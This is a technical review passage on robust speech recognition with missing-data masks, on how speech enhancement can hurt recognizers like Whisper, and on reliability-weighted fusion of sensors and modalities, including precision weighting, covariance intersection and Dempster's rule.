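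But the classifier also relies on the assumption that only the speech has a clear pitch. The relative improvement was smallest in music, and Seltzer and colleagues suggest that the music's own harmonics made the pitch estimates unreliable. The two pitch features also don't apply to unvoiced consonants such as "s" and "f", which are made without vibrating the vocal cords. These consonants are quiet, so noise covers them first, and noise-based methods often estimate their energy as negative and discard them. In a test with oracle masks in white noise, repairing only these hard-to-estimate unvoiced segments helped recognition more than repairing only the voiced ones.

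Demange and colleagues took the opposite approach and modeled the noises. They trained a mask estimator for each of 28 environments (four noises at seven levels) and combined the resulting masks according to how probable each environment was given the sound. Average digit accuracy was 81.5% on the four noises used in training and 77.4% on four others. Some of this drop may be because the new noises were harder.

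### Grouping cells by pitch, location and time

When two people talk at once, or someone talks over music, the recording contains several pitches, and the system has to group the time-frequency cells by source. *Decoding speech in the presence of other sources* (Barker, Cooke and Ellis, 2005) describes cues that listeners also use. Cells probably come from the same source if their frequencies are multiples of one pitch, if they start or stop at the same moment, or if they form a continuous track. With two microphones, the system can also use location, because a sound from the left reaches the left microphone slightly earlier and is usually a little louder there.

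Pitch and location can each be used to separate two voices. Either cue fails when the voices share the property it measures, but the other cue can still separate them. Unvoiced consonants have no pitch, so grouping by pitch leaves gaps within words.

Echoes are a harder case because they are also speech, with nearly the same pitch as the direct sound. Brown, Palomäki and Barker, in *A Missing Data Approach for Robust Automatic Speech Recognition*, used timing instead. Direct speech arrives before its echoes, so they kept cells where the energy rose abruptly and discarded those where it was decaying. They adjusted the threshold according to how much the echoes had filled the pauses in the recording.

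In a large room where sound took 1.5 seconds to die away, with the speaker 18 meters from the microphone, this system recognized 63.2% of digits correctly, compared with 59.8% for a recognizer whose features were designed for echoes. Brown and colleagues reached 88.5% with an oracle mask, which marks the reliable parts of the signal correctly, so their estimated mask achieved only about an eighth of the possible gain over the comparison recognizer. In a room where sound died away in 0.7 seconds, the system did slightly worse than the comparison recognizer, scoring 91.9% against 93.5%. Brown and colleagues suggest that their measure of echo couldn't distinguish a mildly reverberant room from one with no echoes.

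Training a classifier on oracle masks doesn't necessarily close the gap. *Recognition of Reverberant Speech by Missing Data Imputation and NMF Feature Enhancement* (Kallasjoki, Gemmeke and colleagues, 2014) compared two such classifiers with a hand-designed timing rule similar to that of Brown and colleagues. The classifiers did better than the rule on the recordings that had supplied their training masks, and about as well as the rule on other simulated rooms. On recordings from a real meeting room, the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) was 67.9% with the rule and 70.9% and 74.1% with the classifiers. The classifiers had apparently learned details of the simulated rooms.

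### What a wrong mask does

The three-channel example shows why errors in the mask can be so damaging. Class A has expected energies of (6, 2, 5) and class B has (3, 5, 5), and noise in channel 2 turns a typical A into (6, 6, 5). The odds favor B by 20 to 1 without a mask, but favor A by 90 to 1 when the recognizer drops channel 2.

Suppose the estimator instead drops channel 1 and keeps channel 2. The sum of squared differences is now 16 for A and 1 for B, so the odds favor B by exp(7.5), or about 1,800 to 1. A wrong mask can be worse than no mask, in this case because it removes the only channel that favored A and keeps the one that the noise corrupted.

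Bounded marginalization makes this worse. It treats the 6 in channel 1 as an upper bound. Almost all of B's bell curve lies below 6, but only half of A's does, so the odds for B double to about 3,600 to 1.

The wrong mask also makes the recognizer more confident, raising the posterior of B from 95% with no mask to above 99.9%. A system that abstained whenever its confidence was below 99% would abstain without the mask but answer wrongly with it.

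A mask that is only too strict does less harm. If the estimator drops both channel 1 and channel 2, plain marginalization leaves only channel 3, which both classes fit equally well. The odds are then even, which gives the system a reason to abstain. This favors strict thresholds, although an overly strict mask will discard evidence in every recording.

Barker, Cooke and Ellis added artificial bursts of noise to a recording of someone saying the digits "1159" and estimated the mask from the quiet start of the recording. The bursts were mistaken for speech, and the recognizer output "81o85898", where "o" is the spoken "oh".

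### Choosing the mask and the words together

All the methods so far choose the mask before recognition begins. But the recognizer's word models can help identify which cells could be speech, since a burst of noise rarely fits any word. Barker and colleagues developed fragment decoding, which uses these models to search for the words and the mask at the same time.

The decoder can't try every possible mask. One second of sound, split into 32 frequency channels and 100 time slices, has 3,200 cells and therefore 2³²⁰⁰ binary masks. The decoder reduces this number by dividing the spectrogram into fragments, regions in which a single source seems to dominate every cell. All the cells in a fragment must have the same label, so N fragments allow only 2ᴺ masks.

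1. When a fragment begins, the decoder copies every partial hypothesis that it is considering. One copy labels the fragment as speech and the other labels it as background.
2. The decoder scores each copy against the models of words. Speech cells count as exact values, and background cells count only as ceilings on the speech, as in bounded marginalization.
3. When a fragment ends, the decoder compares hypotheses that are in the same state of the word models and differ only in how they labeled that fragment. It deletes the less probable ones.
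4. At the end of the recording, it outputs the most probable combination of words and labels.

The deletions don't affect the result as long as the label of one fragment doesn't change the probability of later labels. From the end of the fragment onward, the two hypotheses would gain the same scores, so the lower-scoring one would stay lower. The deletions also keep the search small. Recordings often had more than 100 fragments, but no more than ten overlapped at any moment, and the decoder considered fewer than four labelings per slice on average.

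In the three-channel example, most of the decoder's confidence comes from how the channels are grouped into fragments, which makes it vulnerable to grouping errors. If each channel is a separate fragment and all masks have equal prior probability, the best mask for A drops channel 2 and the best mask for B drops channel 1. A scores higher, but by less than 2 to 1, because the decoder can choose the mask that suits B. If channels 1 and 3 instead share a pitch, they form a single fragment. Any mask that drops channel 1 must then also drop channel 3, which B fits perfectly, and A's lead grows to more than 6 to 1.

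Barker and colleagues observe the same trade-off. With very small fragments, the decoder can piece together false words from parts of several sounds. With large fragments, it can't correct a fragment that already mixes speech and noise.

They made their own fragments crudely, by taking the regions that a stationary noise estimate marked as speech, cutting them into four frequency bands, and treating each connected region in a band as a fragment. They tested the decoder on digits in factory noise, which combines a steady background with unpredictable hammer blows. At 5 dB, a standard recognizer had a word error rate of over 59%. Missing-data recognition with the fixed mask reduced this to 29.9%, and fragment decoding reduced it to 21.9%. When given "1159" with artificial bursts, the decoder returned "81159", with just one extra digit.

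Most of the improvement therefore came from using a mask at all, and the joint search removed about a quarter of the remaining errors. Oracle masks still did far better as the noise increased. The method needed a tuning factor because the decoder tended to label too many fragments as speech or too many as background. Barker and colleagues weren't sure why it did this. They set the factor on a few recordings at 10 dB and used it for all noise levels.

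### After training on noisy speech

Masks helped most when recognizers had been trained only on clean speech. In tests by Kallasjoki and colleagues on simulated reverberant sentences, imputation with an estimated mask reduced a clean-trained recognizer's word error rate from 51.8% to 39.1%. Training on reverberant speech without a mask reduced it to 29.6%, and adding the mask lowered it only to 27.3%. Once the recognizer also adapted to each room, the mask changed the error rate by less than one percentage point.

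Recognizers have since learned from far more varied sound. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings from the web, many of them noisy. Meanwhile, neural networks now produce the masks used to clean up a recording before recognition. The network takes the noisy spectrogram and produces a number for each cell, and the system multiplies the cell by that number. Developers train the network on mixtures of known speech and noise, assuming that later recordings will resemble them. The number scales the cell's volume rather than giving the probability that the cell is reliable, and, as with direct masking, the system does not pass it to the recognizer.

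Cleaning of this kind can make recognition worse. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested it for EkaCare, an Indian company that transcribes medical consultations. They ran four speech recognizers on 500 mock consultations, as recorded and with nine kinds of added noise, with and without a mask network called MetricGAN+. The mask increased the error rate in all 40 combinations, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. With hospital background noise at 10 dB, it raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8%. At 50 dB, where the noise has a hundred-thousandth of the power of the speech and there is almost nothing to remove, it still raised the error rate from 6.5% to 9.8%, so the mask must have damaged the speech itself.

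*When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (Islam, Nahar and Hamid, 2026) reports a similar result with SAM-Audio, a large model that extracts a requested sound from a mixture. SAM-Audio raised the error rate of all five Whisper models on both Bengali and English speech, from 65.8% to 77.4% for the largest model on Bengali. The English results are less reliable. Even on the original recordings, the largest model made more errors than there were words, while a much smaller one had an error rate of 10.5%, which suggests a fault in the setup.

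Each study tested only one system, so neither shows that every mask is harmful. *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared six systems in front of Whisper large-v3. All six made the recordings cleaner by standard measures of sound quality, but only one lowered Whisper's error rate, from 6.5% to 6.1%. MetricGAN+, the system Chondhekar and colleagues tested, was one of the more damaging, raising the error rate to 10.6%.

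Huo and colleagues then varied the strength of the mask by raising each of its numbers to a power α between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the recording unchanged and 1 applies the full mask. At α = 0.25, a cell that the full mask would reduce to a sixteenth of its amplitude falls only to a half. Masks from a network called FRCRN lowered Whisper's error rate from 6.4% to 5.6% at α = 0.25, but raised it to 6.5% at full strength. The older recognizer wav2vec 2.0 did best with a nearly full mask, which reduced its error rate from 17.1% to 10.2%. In a reverberant test, even the best strength made almost no difference to Whisper's error rate, and the full mask raised it from 24.0% to 25.8%.

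The likely explanation is that a mask removes noise, which Whisper has learned to handle, but adds distortions that were rare or absent in its training data. For a weak recognizer, removing the noise helps more than the distortions hurt.

A related remedy, observation adding, mixes some of the original recording back into the cleaned one. *Reducing the Gap Between Pretrained Speech Enhancement and Recognition Models* (2025) describes the usual form, which gives the original a preset weight ω and the cleaned version 1 − ω. In *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose ω for each recording. On real recordings from the CHiME-4 collection, their system reduced the smallest Whisper model's error rate from 35.0% to 26.1%, but the large model's only from 6.7% to 6.2%. An older mask network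 raised the large model's error rate to 7.6%, even with observation adding.

The right amount of trust in the mask therefore varies between recordings. When Huo and colleagues used the correct transcripts to pick the best strength for each recording, Whisper's error rate fell to 3.7%, compared with 5.6% for the best single strength. Some of that gain is luck, because they chose the best of 21 attempts in hindsight. The gain without transcripts has so far been much smaller. On CHiME-4, Shen and colleagues reached an error rate of 6.4% with ω fixed at 0.2 and 6.2% when their network set ω.

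## Combining sensors and modalities by reliability

Mixing a cleaned recording with the original is one case of the general problem of combining several estimates of the same thing, some better than others, into one answer. If the estimates are numbers and their errors are independent and of known size, simple algebra gives the best combination. The problem is harder when the estimates share errors, when the answer is a class such as a word, or when the system has to learn how reliable each source is.

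### Precision weighting

Suppose two sensors measure the same distance. Their readings x₁ and x₂ are right on average, and their errors are independent, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². If the system gives the first reading a weight of w and the second 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

V is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which happens when wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂². Solving for w gives

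w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

So each weight is proportional to the sensor's precision. Putting this w into the first formula gives 1/V = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². The precisions add, so even a poor second sensor improves the estimate, provided its variance is stated correctly.

For example, a camera measures the distance to the car ahead as 20 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and a radar measures it as 24 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. (Real radars usually measure distance better than cameras, but the arithmetic is the same.) The precisions are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 20.8 m, with a standard deviation of 0.89 m.

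If fog raises the camera's true standard deviation to 8 m but the camera still reports 1 m, the weights don't change and the system still reports 0.89 m. The actual variance is 0.8² × 64 + 0.2² × 4, or about 41, so the standard deviation is 6.4 m. The radar alone would have achieved 2 m, so this is catastrophic fusion. Lighter fog can cause it too, because the combination becomes worse than the radar alone once the camera's true standard deviation passes about 2.4 m.

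If the camera had correctly reported a deviation of 8 m, its weight would have fallen to 0.06 and the combined deviation would have been 1.94 m, slightly better than the radar's. Overstating the camera's deviation does much less harm than understating it. If the camera reports 8 m on a clear day when its true deviation is 1 m, the combined deviation is 1.88 m, so the system makes little use of a good camera but still does no worse than the radar.

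Comparing the two readings provides a partial check. If both sensors report their errors correctly, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of 2.24 m and should exceed 4.5 m only about 5% of the time. In the fog, it would exceed 4.5 m about 59% of the time. A large difference is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which sensor is at fault, and it may never appear if both sensors fail at once.

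### Shared errors

If a second camera replaces the radar, both sensors have a standard deviation of 1 m. Precision weighting then averages the two readings and gives a calculated deviation of 0.71 m. But both cameras are affected by the same air and probably use the same software, so their errors are likely to be in the same direction. If the correlation between the errors is ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + ρ)/2. With ρ = 0.9, the actual deviation is 0.97 m, hardly better than one camera.

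The system has counted mostly the same evidence twice, and adding more cameras widens the gap between the reported and actual deviation. With ten cameras, the reported deviation falls to 0.32 m, while the actual one is still 0.95 m.

A designer who knows the correlation can include it in the calculation. Often nobody does. Two vehicles that exchange position estimates, for instance, may each receive information that they sent out earlier. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection for such cases in 1997. It averages the precisions where precision weighting adds them:

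1/V = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

ω lies between 0 and 1, and the system usually chooses it to make V as small as possible. The reported variance is never too small, however correlated the sensors' errors are, as long as neither sensor's own reported variance is too small. For the two cameras, this method gives a standard deviation of 1 m, close to the true 0.97 m.

However, the system loses most of the benefit of independent sensors. If the two cameras' errors were independent, the deviation would be 0.71 m, but the system would still report 1 m. With the camera and the radar, V is smallest at ω = 1, which means using the camera alone. When estimating a single number, covariance intersection amounts to picking the sensor with the smaller reported variance.

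Covariance intersection is more useful when the sensors are accurate in different directions. Suppose one sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1 m sideways and 4 m in distance, and the other's has 4 m sideways and 1 m in distance. With ω = 0.5, the combined standard deviation is 1.37 m in both directions, compared with 0.97 m if the errors were known to be independent.

Covariance intersection doesn't protect against the fog either. The camera still reports a standard deviation of 1 m, so the system would use the camera alone, and the estimate's actual standard deviation would be 8 m instead of 6.4 m.

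### Stream exponents and products of experts

A system can't average "five" and "nine" as it averages 20 m and 24 m, so it combines their probabilities. Audio-visual speech recognizers, which use a video of the speaker's lips as well as the sound, were an early application. In those built on hidden Markov models, each state had one likelihood for the sound and another for the picture. The recognizer raised each likelihood to a power and multiplied the results:

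score = P(sound | state)^λₐ × P(picture | state)^λᵥ

The powers λₐ and λᵥ are called stream exponents. Engineers typically tuned them on recordings with known noise levels or computed them from an estimated signal-to-noise ratio.

Suppose noise has covered the consonants of "five", and the sound favors "nine" by 20 to 1. The lips favor "five" by 10 to 1, because the lower lip touches the upper teeth for an "f" but not for an "n". With both exponents at 1, the recognizer chooses "nine" by 2 to 1. If λₐ is 0.5, the odds from the sound shrink to the square root of 20, about 4.5, and the recognizer chooses "five" by about 2.2 to 1. If λₐ is 0, the likelihood of the sound becomes 1 for every word, and "five" wins by 10 to 1. Marginalization likewise removes the influence of an unreliable spectrogram channel, while an exponent between 0 and 1 only reduces the influence of the evidence it applies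 to.

Geoffrey Hinton introduced the name "product of experts" for a model that multiplies several probability distributions and rescales the result. Here each source m is an expert with a posterior P(y | xₘ) for class y and a weight wₘ:

P(y | all sources) ∝ P(y) × Πₘ [P(y | xₘ) / P(y)]^wₘ

The division is necessary because each posterior already contains the prior P(y), which would otherwise count several times. As a weight goes to zero, its expert's factor goes to 1. If all the weights go to zero, only the prior remains, which is the right answer for a system without evidence.

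Precision weighting is a special case. Raising a bell curve to the power w multiplies its precision by w, so the camera that reports 1 m in the fog would need a weight of 1/64. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) points out that the weight and the expert's variance jointly determine the precision. If a system learns both, training on the final answer can't turn the weight into a calibrated measure of quality, because a low weight with a small variance has the same effect as a high weight with a large variance.

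The right sum for the exponents depends on how independent the sources are. If sound and picture each favor "five" by 10 to 1, exponents of 1 give 100 to 1, which is correct if their errors are independent once the word is known. Exponents of one half give 10 to 1, as if the second source had only repeated the first. For Gaussian distributions, exponents that add up to 1 give the same result as covariance intersection. However, requiring the exponents to add up to 1 prevents a system from lowering the weight of both sources at once.

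When sources are combined by multiplying their probabilities, a faulty source can do harm even with a low weight. If it gives the true class a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, a weight of 0.1 still multiplies that class's score by 10⁻⁴, and if it gives a probability of zero, the score is zero at any positive weight. Averaging the probabilities prevents this, because a source with a weight of 0.1 can lower a class's probability by at most 0.1. But an average is never more confident than its most confident source, so agreement between independent sources doesn't add confidence.

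### Scoring sound and lips

Neural networks can learn from examples how much weight to give each input. In *Watch or Listen*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) first tested two audio-visual speech recognizers that had been trained with noisy sound but only clean video. When parts of both the sound and the video were corrupted, both recognizers did worse at every noise level than one that used only sound. In strong noise, the recognizer that used lip movements to clean up the sound did worse than the other audio-visual one.

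Hong and colleagues responded with new training data and a new design. They covered the speaker's lips with pictures of objects such as cups and fruit, blurred some frames, and added noise to others. Their network computes a reliability score s between 0 and 1 for every feature of the sound and the video at every time step, and strengthens the features accordingly:

new feature = f + f × s

A second network then attends to both streams together, so it can look for information in the video when the sound is poor.

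Under this rule, a score of 0 leaves the feature unchanged and a score of 1 doubles it, so the score alone cannot remove a corrupted source. At most, it makes a good feature count twice as much as a bad one of the same size. Any stronger suppression has to come from the later network.

On sentences from BBC television, with background babble at −5 dB and video in which the lips were covered and also blurred or noisy, the sound-only recognizer had a word error rate of 17.6%. A standard audio-visual recognizer did worse, at 20.2%, even after training on the same kinds of damage. Hong and colleagues' full system had the lowest rate, 13.4%.

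Very little of this improvement came from the scores. Adding the network that attends to both streams reduced the error rate from 20.15% to 13.70%, and adding the reliability scores reduced it to 13.36%. The scores did fall when an object covered the lips, so they contain information about corruption, but the attention network may have learned to find most of it without them.

Badly damaged video also made the system slightly less accurate than a sound-only recognizer on TED talk recordings with clean sound, with an error rate of 2.95% compared with 2.53%.

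### When changing weights beat fixed ones

Many systems train a separate classifier for each modality and take a weighted sum of their outputs, a design known as late fusion. The weights can be fixed or vary with each input. In *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) derived a condition under which weights that vary should do better than fixed ones.

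They considered a choice between two classes and found an upper bound on the expected error on new data. The bound adds up four things: the average training losses of the classifiers, a measure of how complex the classifiers are, the covariance between each classifier's weight and its loss, and a term that shrinks as the training set grows. Loss here is a number that is high when a classifier gives the true class a low probability. A fixed weight has no covariance with anything, so its covariance term is zero. Changing weights give a bound at least as low if two conditions hold for every modality:

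1. The average weight equals the fixed weight.
2. The correlation between the weight and the loss is zero or negative, so that the weight tends to fall when the loss rises.

Suppose a camera-based classifier has a loss of 0.2 on half of the inputs and 2 on the other half. With a fixed weight of 0.5, its weighted loss averages 0.55. If the weight is instead 0.8 on the good inputs and 0.2 on the bad ones, the average weight is still 0.5, but the average weighted loss falls to 0.28. If the system mistakes the good inputs for bad ones and vice versa, the average weighted loss rises to 0.82.

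The condition makes sense, but the theorem proves less than the word "provable" suggests, because it compares only upper bounds, and a method with a smaller upper bound can still make more errors. The theorem also assumes that the system can estimate its own losses well enough to satisfy the second condition, which is the difficult part.

To estimate them, Zhang, Wu and colleagues used the energy score. A classifier produces a raw score fₖ for each class k before turning the scores into probabilities, and the energy is

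energy = −T × log Σₖ exp(fₖ/T)

where T is a constant. With T = 1, raw scores of (8, 1, 1) give an energy of about −8, while scores of (1, 1, 1) give about −2.1. Higher energy means more uncertainty, and the weight falls in a straight line as the energy rises. This wasn't accurate enough by itself, so they also recorded the loss of every training example over many rounds of training. A penalty then discouraged the network from giving a higher weight to examples that had stayed hard.

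The method was tested on photographs of food with text, social-media posts with pictures, and color images of rooms with matching depth images, with half of the modalities corrupted. On the food data in heavy noise, its accuracy was 62.2%, compared with 58.0% for late fusion with fixed weights. The absolute correlation between weight and loss was 0.50 on clean data and 0.74 in heavy noise. The paper describes the correlation on the room images as only mild.

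As with the audio-visual recognizer, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the weights. On one set of room images with heavy noise, accuracy was 52.0% with fixed weights and no penalty, 55.1% with changing weights alone, 55.4% with the penalty alone, and 55.8% with both. The penalty seems to have made the classifiers themselves more robust, so most of the improvement was available without changing the weights.

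### Evidence and Dempster's rule

Probabilities that sum to one don't show how much evidence is behind them, as with the digit recognizer that received only a door slam. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that tracks the amount of evidence. In the paper, a view is a source of evidence, which may be a sensor or one of several sets of features from the same image.

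1. A neural network for each view produces an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of K classes.
2. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters αₖ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. More evidence makes it narrower.
3. With S as the sum of all the αₖ, the view's belief in class k is bₖ = eₖ/S and its uncertainty is u = K/S. The beliefs and the uncertainty sum to 1.
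4. Dempster's rule combines the views, two at a time.

With three classes and evidence of (40, 1, 1), S is 45, the belief in the first class is 0.89, and the uncertainty is 0.07. With no evidence, every belief is 0 and the uncertainty is 1.

Dempster's rule comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalization of probability theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. For two views it gives

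bₖ = (bₖ¹bₖ² + bₖ¹u² + bₖ²u¹) / (1 − C)

u = u¹u² / (1 − C)

where the raised 1 and 2 label the views and are not powers. The three products in the first formula cover the cases in which both views support class k or one supports it while the other is uncertain. C is the conflict, the total of all products in which the two views support different classes. The rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

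A view that yields no evidence has an uncertainty of 1, and combining it with another view leaves the other view's result unchanged. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports this behavior with sound and text. As noise made the sound uninformative, its uncertainty approached 1 and the system relied on the text. This works only if the network produces little evidence when its input is bad. A network that produced strong evidence from noise would be like the camera that reports 1 m in fog.

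Han and colleagues train the networks to produce more evidence for the right class, with a penalty that pushes the evidence for wrong classes toward zero. They compared their method, which used every view, with four other uncertainty methods that each used only their best single view. Their method reached 92.0% accuracy on a set of face images, compared with 84.4% for the best of the others, and 67.7% on images of 15 kinds of scenes, compared with 53.0%. When all the methods used every view, theirs was only competitive on clean data, but it did better than the others when noise was added to half of the views.

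Dempster's rule also assumes that the views are independent, but in several of these tests they were different descriptions of the same picture. If a second view merely repeats the first view's evidence of (40, 1, 1), combining the two raises the evidence for the first class from 40 to 613 and lowers the uncertainty from 0.07 to 0.005. This is the same double counting as with the two cameras, but stronger.

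### Zadeh's example

Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. In his example, one doctor believes a patient has meningitis with 99% probability and a brain tumor with 1%, while another believes the patient has a concussion with 99% probability and a brain tumor with 1%. The conflict C is 0.9999. After the rule discards it, only the tumor remains, so the combined belief in a tumor is 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

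Defenders of the rule, including Rolf Haenni in 2005, reply that the conclusion follows from the inputs. The first doctor ruled out a concussion and the second ruled out meningitis. If both are entirely reliable and the patient has one of the three conditions, it has to be the tumor. Multiplying the two doctors' probabilities and rescaling them gives the same answer, so the problem isn't peculiar to Dempster's rule. In any product of experts, one expert can veto an option by assigning it zero probability.

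On this view, the mistake is to treat the doctors as infallible. Shafer's version of the theory allows for discounting, which moves part of a source's belief to uncertainty according to how unreliable the source is. Even a 1% chance that each doctor is unreliable changes the combined belief to 49% for meningitis, 49% for a concussion and about 1.5% for a tumor.

Others changed the rule. Ronald Yager proposed in 1987 counting the conflict as uncertainty. The doctors' combined uncertainty is then 99.99%, a clear signal to order more tests. But one bad source can cancel the evidence from a good one, and the order in which the system combines three or more sources can change the result.

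Han and colleagues' method automatically includes a small discount, because finite evidence always leaves some uncertainty. It therefore can't reproduce Zadeh's example exactly, but it still discards the conflict. Suppose two views have evidence of (40, 1, 1) and (1, 40, 1), which strongly support different classes. Dempster's rule gives each of those classes a belief of 0.48 and reduces the uncertainty from 0.07 in each view to 0.03. The combined uncertainty can never exceed that of the more certain view, however badly the two disagree. A system that abstained only when the uncertainty was high would therefore answer here, even though the two leading classes are tied.

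Later methods have therefore tried other rules. *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024) lists one that uses cumulative fusion, which in effect adds the views' evidence, and another that uses averaging. For the repeated view, adding gives evidence of 80 and averaging gives 40, compared with 613 under Dempster's rule. Only averaging avoids counting the repetition as new evidence, but it also doesn't increase the evidence when independent views agree.

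Another limitation is that the method can't assign belief to a group of classes such as "five or nine", as full Dempster–Shafer theory can. With K classes there are up to 2^K such groups, and Han and colleagues explain in their follow-up, *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022), that they kept only the single classes and the overall uncertainty to make the calculation manageable.

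Suppose the sound contains only the vowel shared by "five" and "nine", and the lips show the "f" shared by "four" and "five". If each source assigns a belief of 0.9 to its pair of words, the full rule gives no conflict and a belief of 0.81 in "five". In the simplified version, each source must split its 0.9 between two words. The rule then gives a conflict of 0.61, even though the sources are consistent, and a belief of 0.75 in "five". *Multi-view Random-set Learning* (2026) criticizes evidential methods for pushing each view to single out one class in this way, even when the view can only narrow down the choice.

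### Credibility from context

A microphone that is reliable in a quiet room may be useless in a crowd. *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines its sources according to the context of each input.

The method uses a probabilistic circuit, a network that represents a joint probability distribution using only sums and products. It starts from simple distributions over single variables. Product nodes multiply distributions over separate variables, and sum nodes take weighted mixtures. This structure lets the circuit marginalize out a variable exactly and quickly, as is done with a spectrogram channel. A neural network summarizes all the modalities, and a second network uses the summary to set the sum nodes' weights for each input.

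The credibility of a modality is the change in the answer when the circuit leaves that modality out:

credibility of i = KL( P(y | all modalities, context) ‖ P(y | all except i, context) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. One version of the system uses the circuit's prediction directly. Another rescales the credibilities to sum to 1 and uses them to weight an average of the modalities' separate predictions.

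This credibility score measures how much an input changes the answer, which can differ from how reliable the input is. A faulty camera that changes the probability of "pedestrian" from 90% to 10% gets a high score, while a perfect radar that only confirms what the camera already showed gets zero. The score indicates reliability only if the circuit has already learned to ignore bad inputs.

To test the method, Tenali and colleagues built a benchmark in which one modality is clear but wrong. One version pairs handwritten digits with recordings of spoken digits. In training, they replaced 70% of the images of 1, 5 and 8 with images of other digits, and 70% of the recordings of 0, 6 and 7 with recordings of other digits. When they did this to all test examples of those digits, the accuracy of systems with fixed credibility fell from about 99% to about 70%. A system that always followed one modality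 would do about as badly, since each modality is wrong for three of the ten digits. The new system, with all its parts trained together, reached 99.6%.

That figure is higher than its 99.2% accuracy without any conflict. On images of rooms with depth data, accuracy in one setup rose from 55.9% to 64.2% as the conflict increased. Tenali and colleagues suggest that the added conflict disrupts the dominance of one modality. For the digits, a simpler explanation is that corruption narrows the answer to three options, because they corrupted only images of 1, 5 and 8. The method as they define it also receives a map of the corruption as an input, although they say a system could estimate this map from the data.

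The results show that a network can learn when to prefer one modality if the training examples contain the same pattern of faults as the test. Tenali and colleagues compared their system only with versions that had fixed credibility, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would beat the other learned methods. The system also can't handle a missing modality, because it needs all of them to work out the context. Tenali and colleagues acknowledge that their corruptions are artificial and depend on the class, and they propose tests on real sensor failures.

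### Newer comparisons

Changing the weights can make a system worse. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that the method of Han and colleagues was less accurate than late fusion with fixed weights at every noise level they tested on one of their two sets of room images. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers two explanations for such failures.

Common estimates of uncertainty respond too little to both mild and extreme noise. In a test on videos of acted emotional speech, one widely used estimate hardly reacted to mild noise in the video and still gave the video considerable weight when the noise was extreme. *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) gives a reason: networks rarely have true values of uncertainty to learn from, so they rely on substitutes that may not reflect reliability.

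The weighting rule can also be badly scaled. *URMF* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts with text and images, computes each modality's weight from exp(1/variance). With variances of 1 and 4, this gives the better source a weight of 0.68, compared with 0.80 under precision weighting. If both variances are ten times smaller, the weight rises to 0.999, although the ratio between them is unchanged.

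Wei and colleagues' second explanation is that the modality that is harder to learn from loses influence twice. Their network relied about four times as much on sound as on video, because sound is easier to learn from. A low reliability weight then reduced the video's influence even further.

They therefore add known amounts of noise during training and use those amounts as the true values when teaching a small network to estimate noise. They also measure how much the answer changes when they remove each modality, and raise the weight of the neglected one. This second step uses nearly the same measurement as Tenali and colleagues' credibility measure, but gives a modality with more influence a lower weight instead of a higher one.

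The table gives accuracy in percent on clean data and on data where half of the examples have heavy random noise. The first pair of columns is for posts with text and images, and the second is for acted emotional speech with sound and video.

| Method | Posts, clean | Posts, noisy | Speech, clean | Speech, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, fixed weights | 76.9 | 55.2 | 58.8 | 47.0 |
| Han and colleagues | 74.9 | 60.4 | 65.4 | 53.4 |
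| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | 78.1 | 61.3 | 66.9 | 54.2 |
| Wei and colleagues | 80.8 | 63.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |

All three learned methods beat fixed weights in noise, and the newest has a large lead on speech. It was trained on the same Gaussian noise used in this test, which gives it an advantage, but it kept a similar lead with isolated bad pixels, which its estimator hadn't been trained on. That is encouraging, though both kinds of noise are artificial. In *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion*, the learned weights also responded inconsistently to unfamiliar corruption.

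In *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that evidence from different networks is on the same scale. Multiplying all of a view's evidence by a constant changes its uncertainty but not the proportion of evidence for each class. For example, evidence of (4, 1, 1) gives an uncertainty of 0.33, while (40, 10, 10) gives 0.05. In a small experiment, they changed this scale just by giving one network a different number of layers. A view could therefore gain influence because of its network's design rather than the quality of its data.

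Their system uses a router, a network that takes all the views together as input and sets how much each one's evidence counts. They compared it with 15 other methods on 14 data sets, with five runs each. On aerial images of land use, it was 80.5% accurate, compared with 61.0% for Han and colleagues' method. On face images, the figures were 97.9% and 91.3%.

The router probably accounts for only a small part of these gains. When it was replaced with weights based on each view's own uncertainty and the rest of the system was kept, the best version was only 0.9 percentage points less accurate on average over six data sets. The router's weights also had a correlation of 0.78 with each view's average accuracy, but only 0.18 with whether the view was right on a given example. The router had largely learned which views are usually good, which fixed weights can also express.

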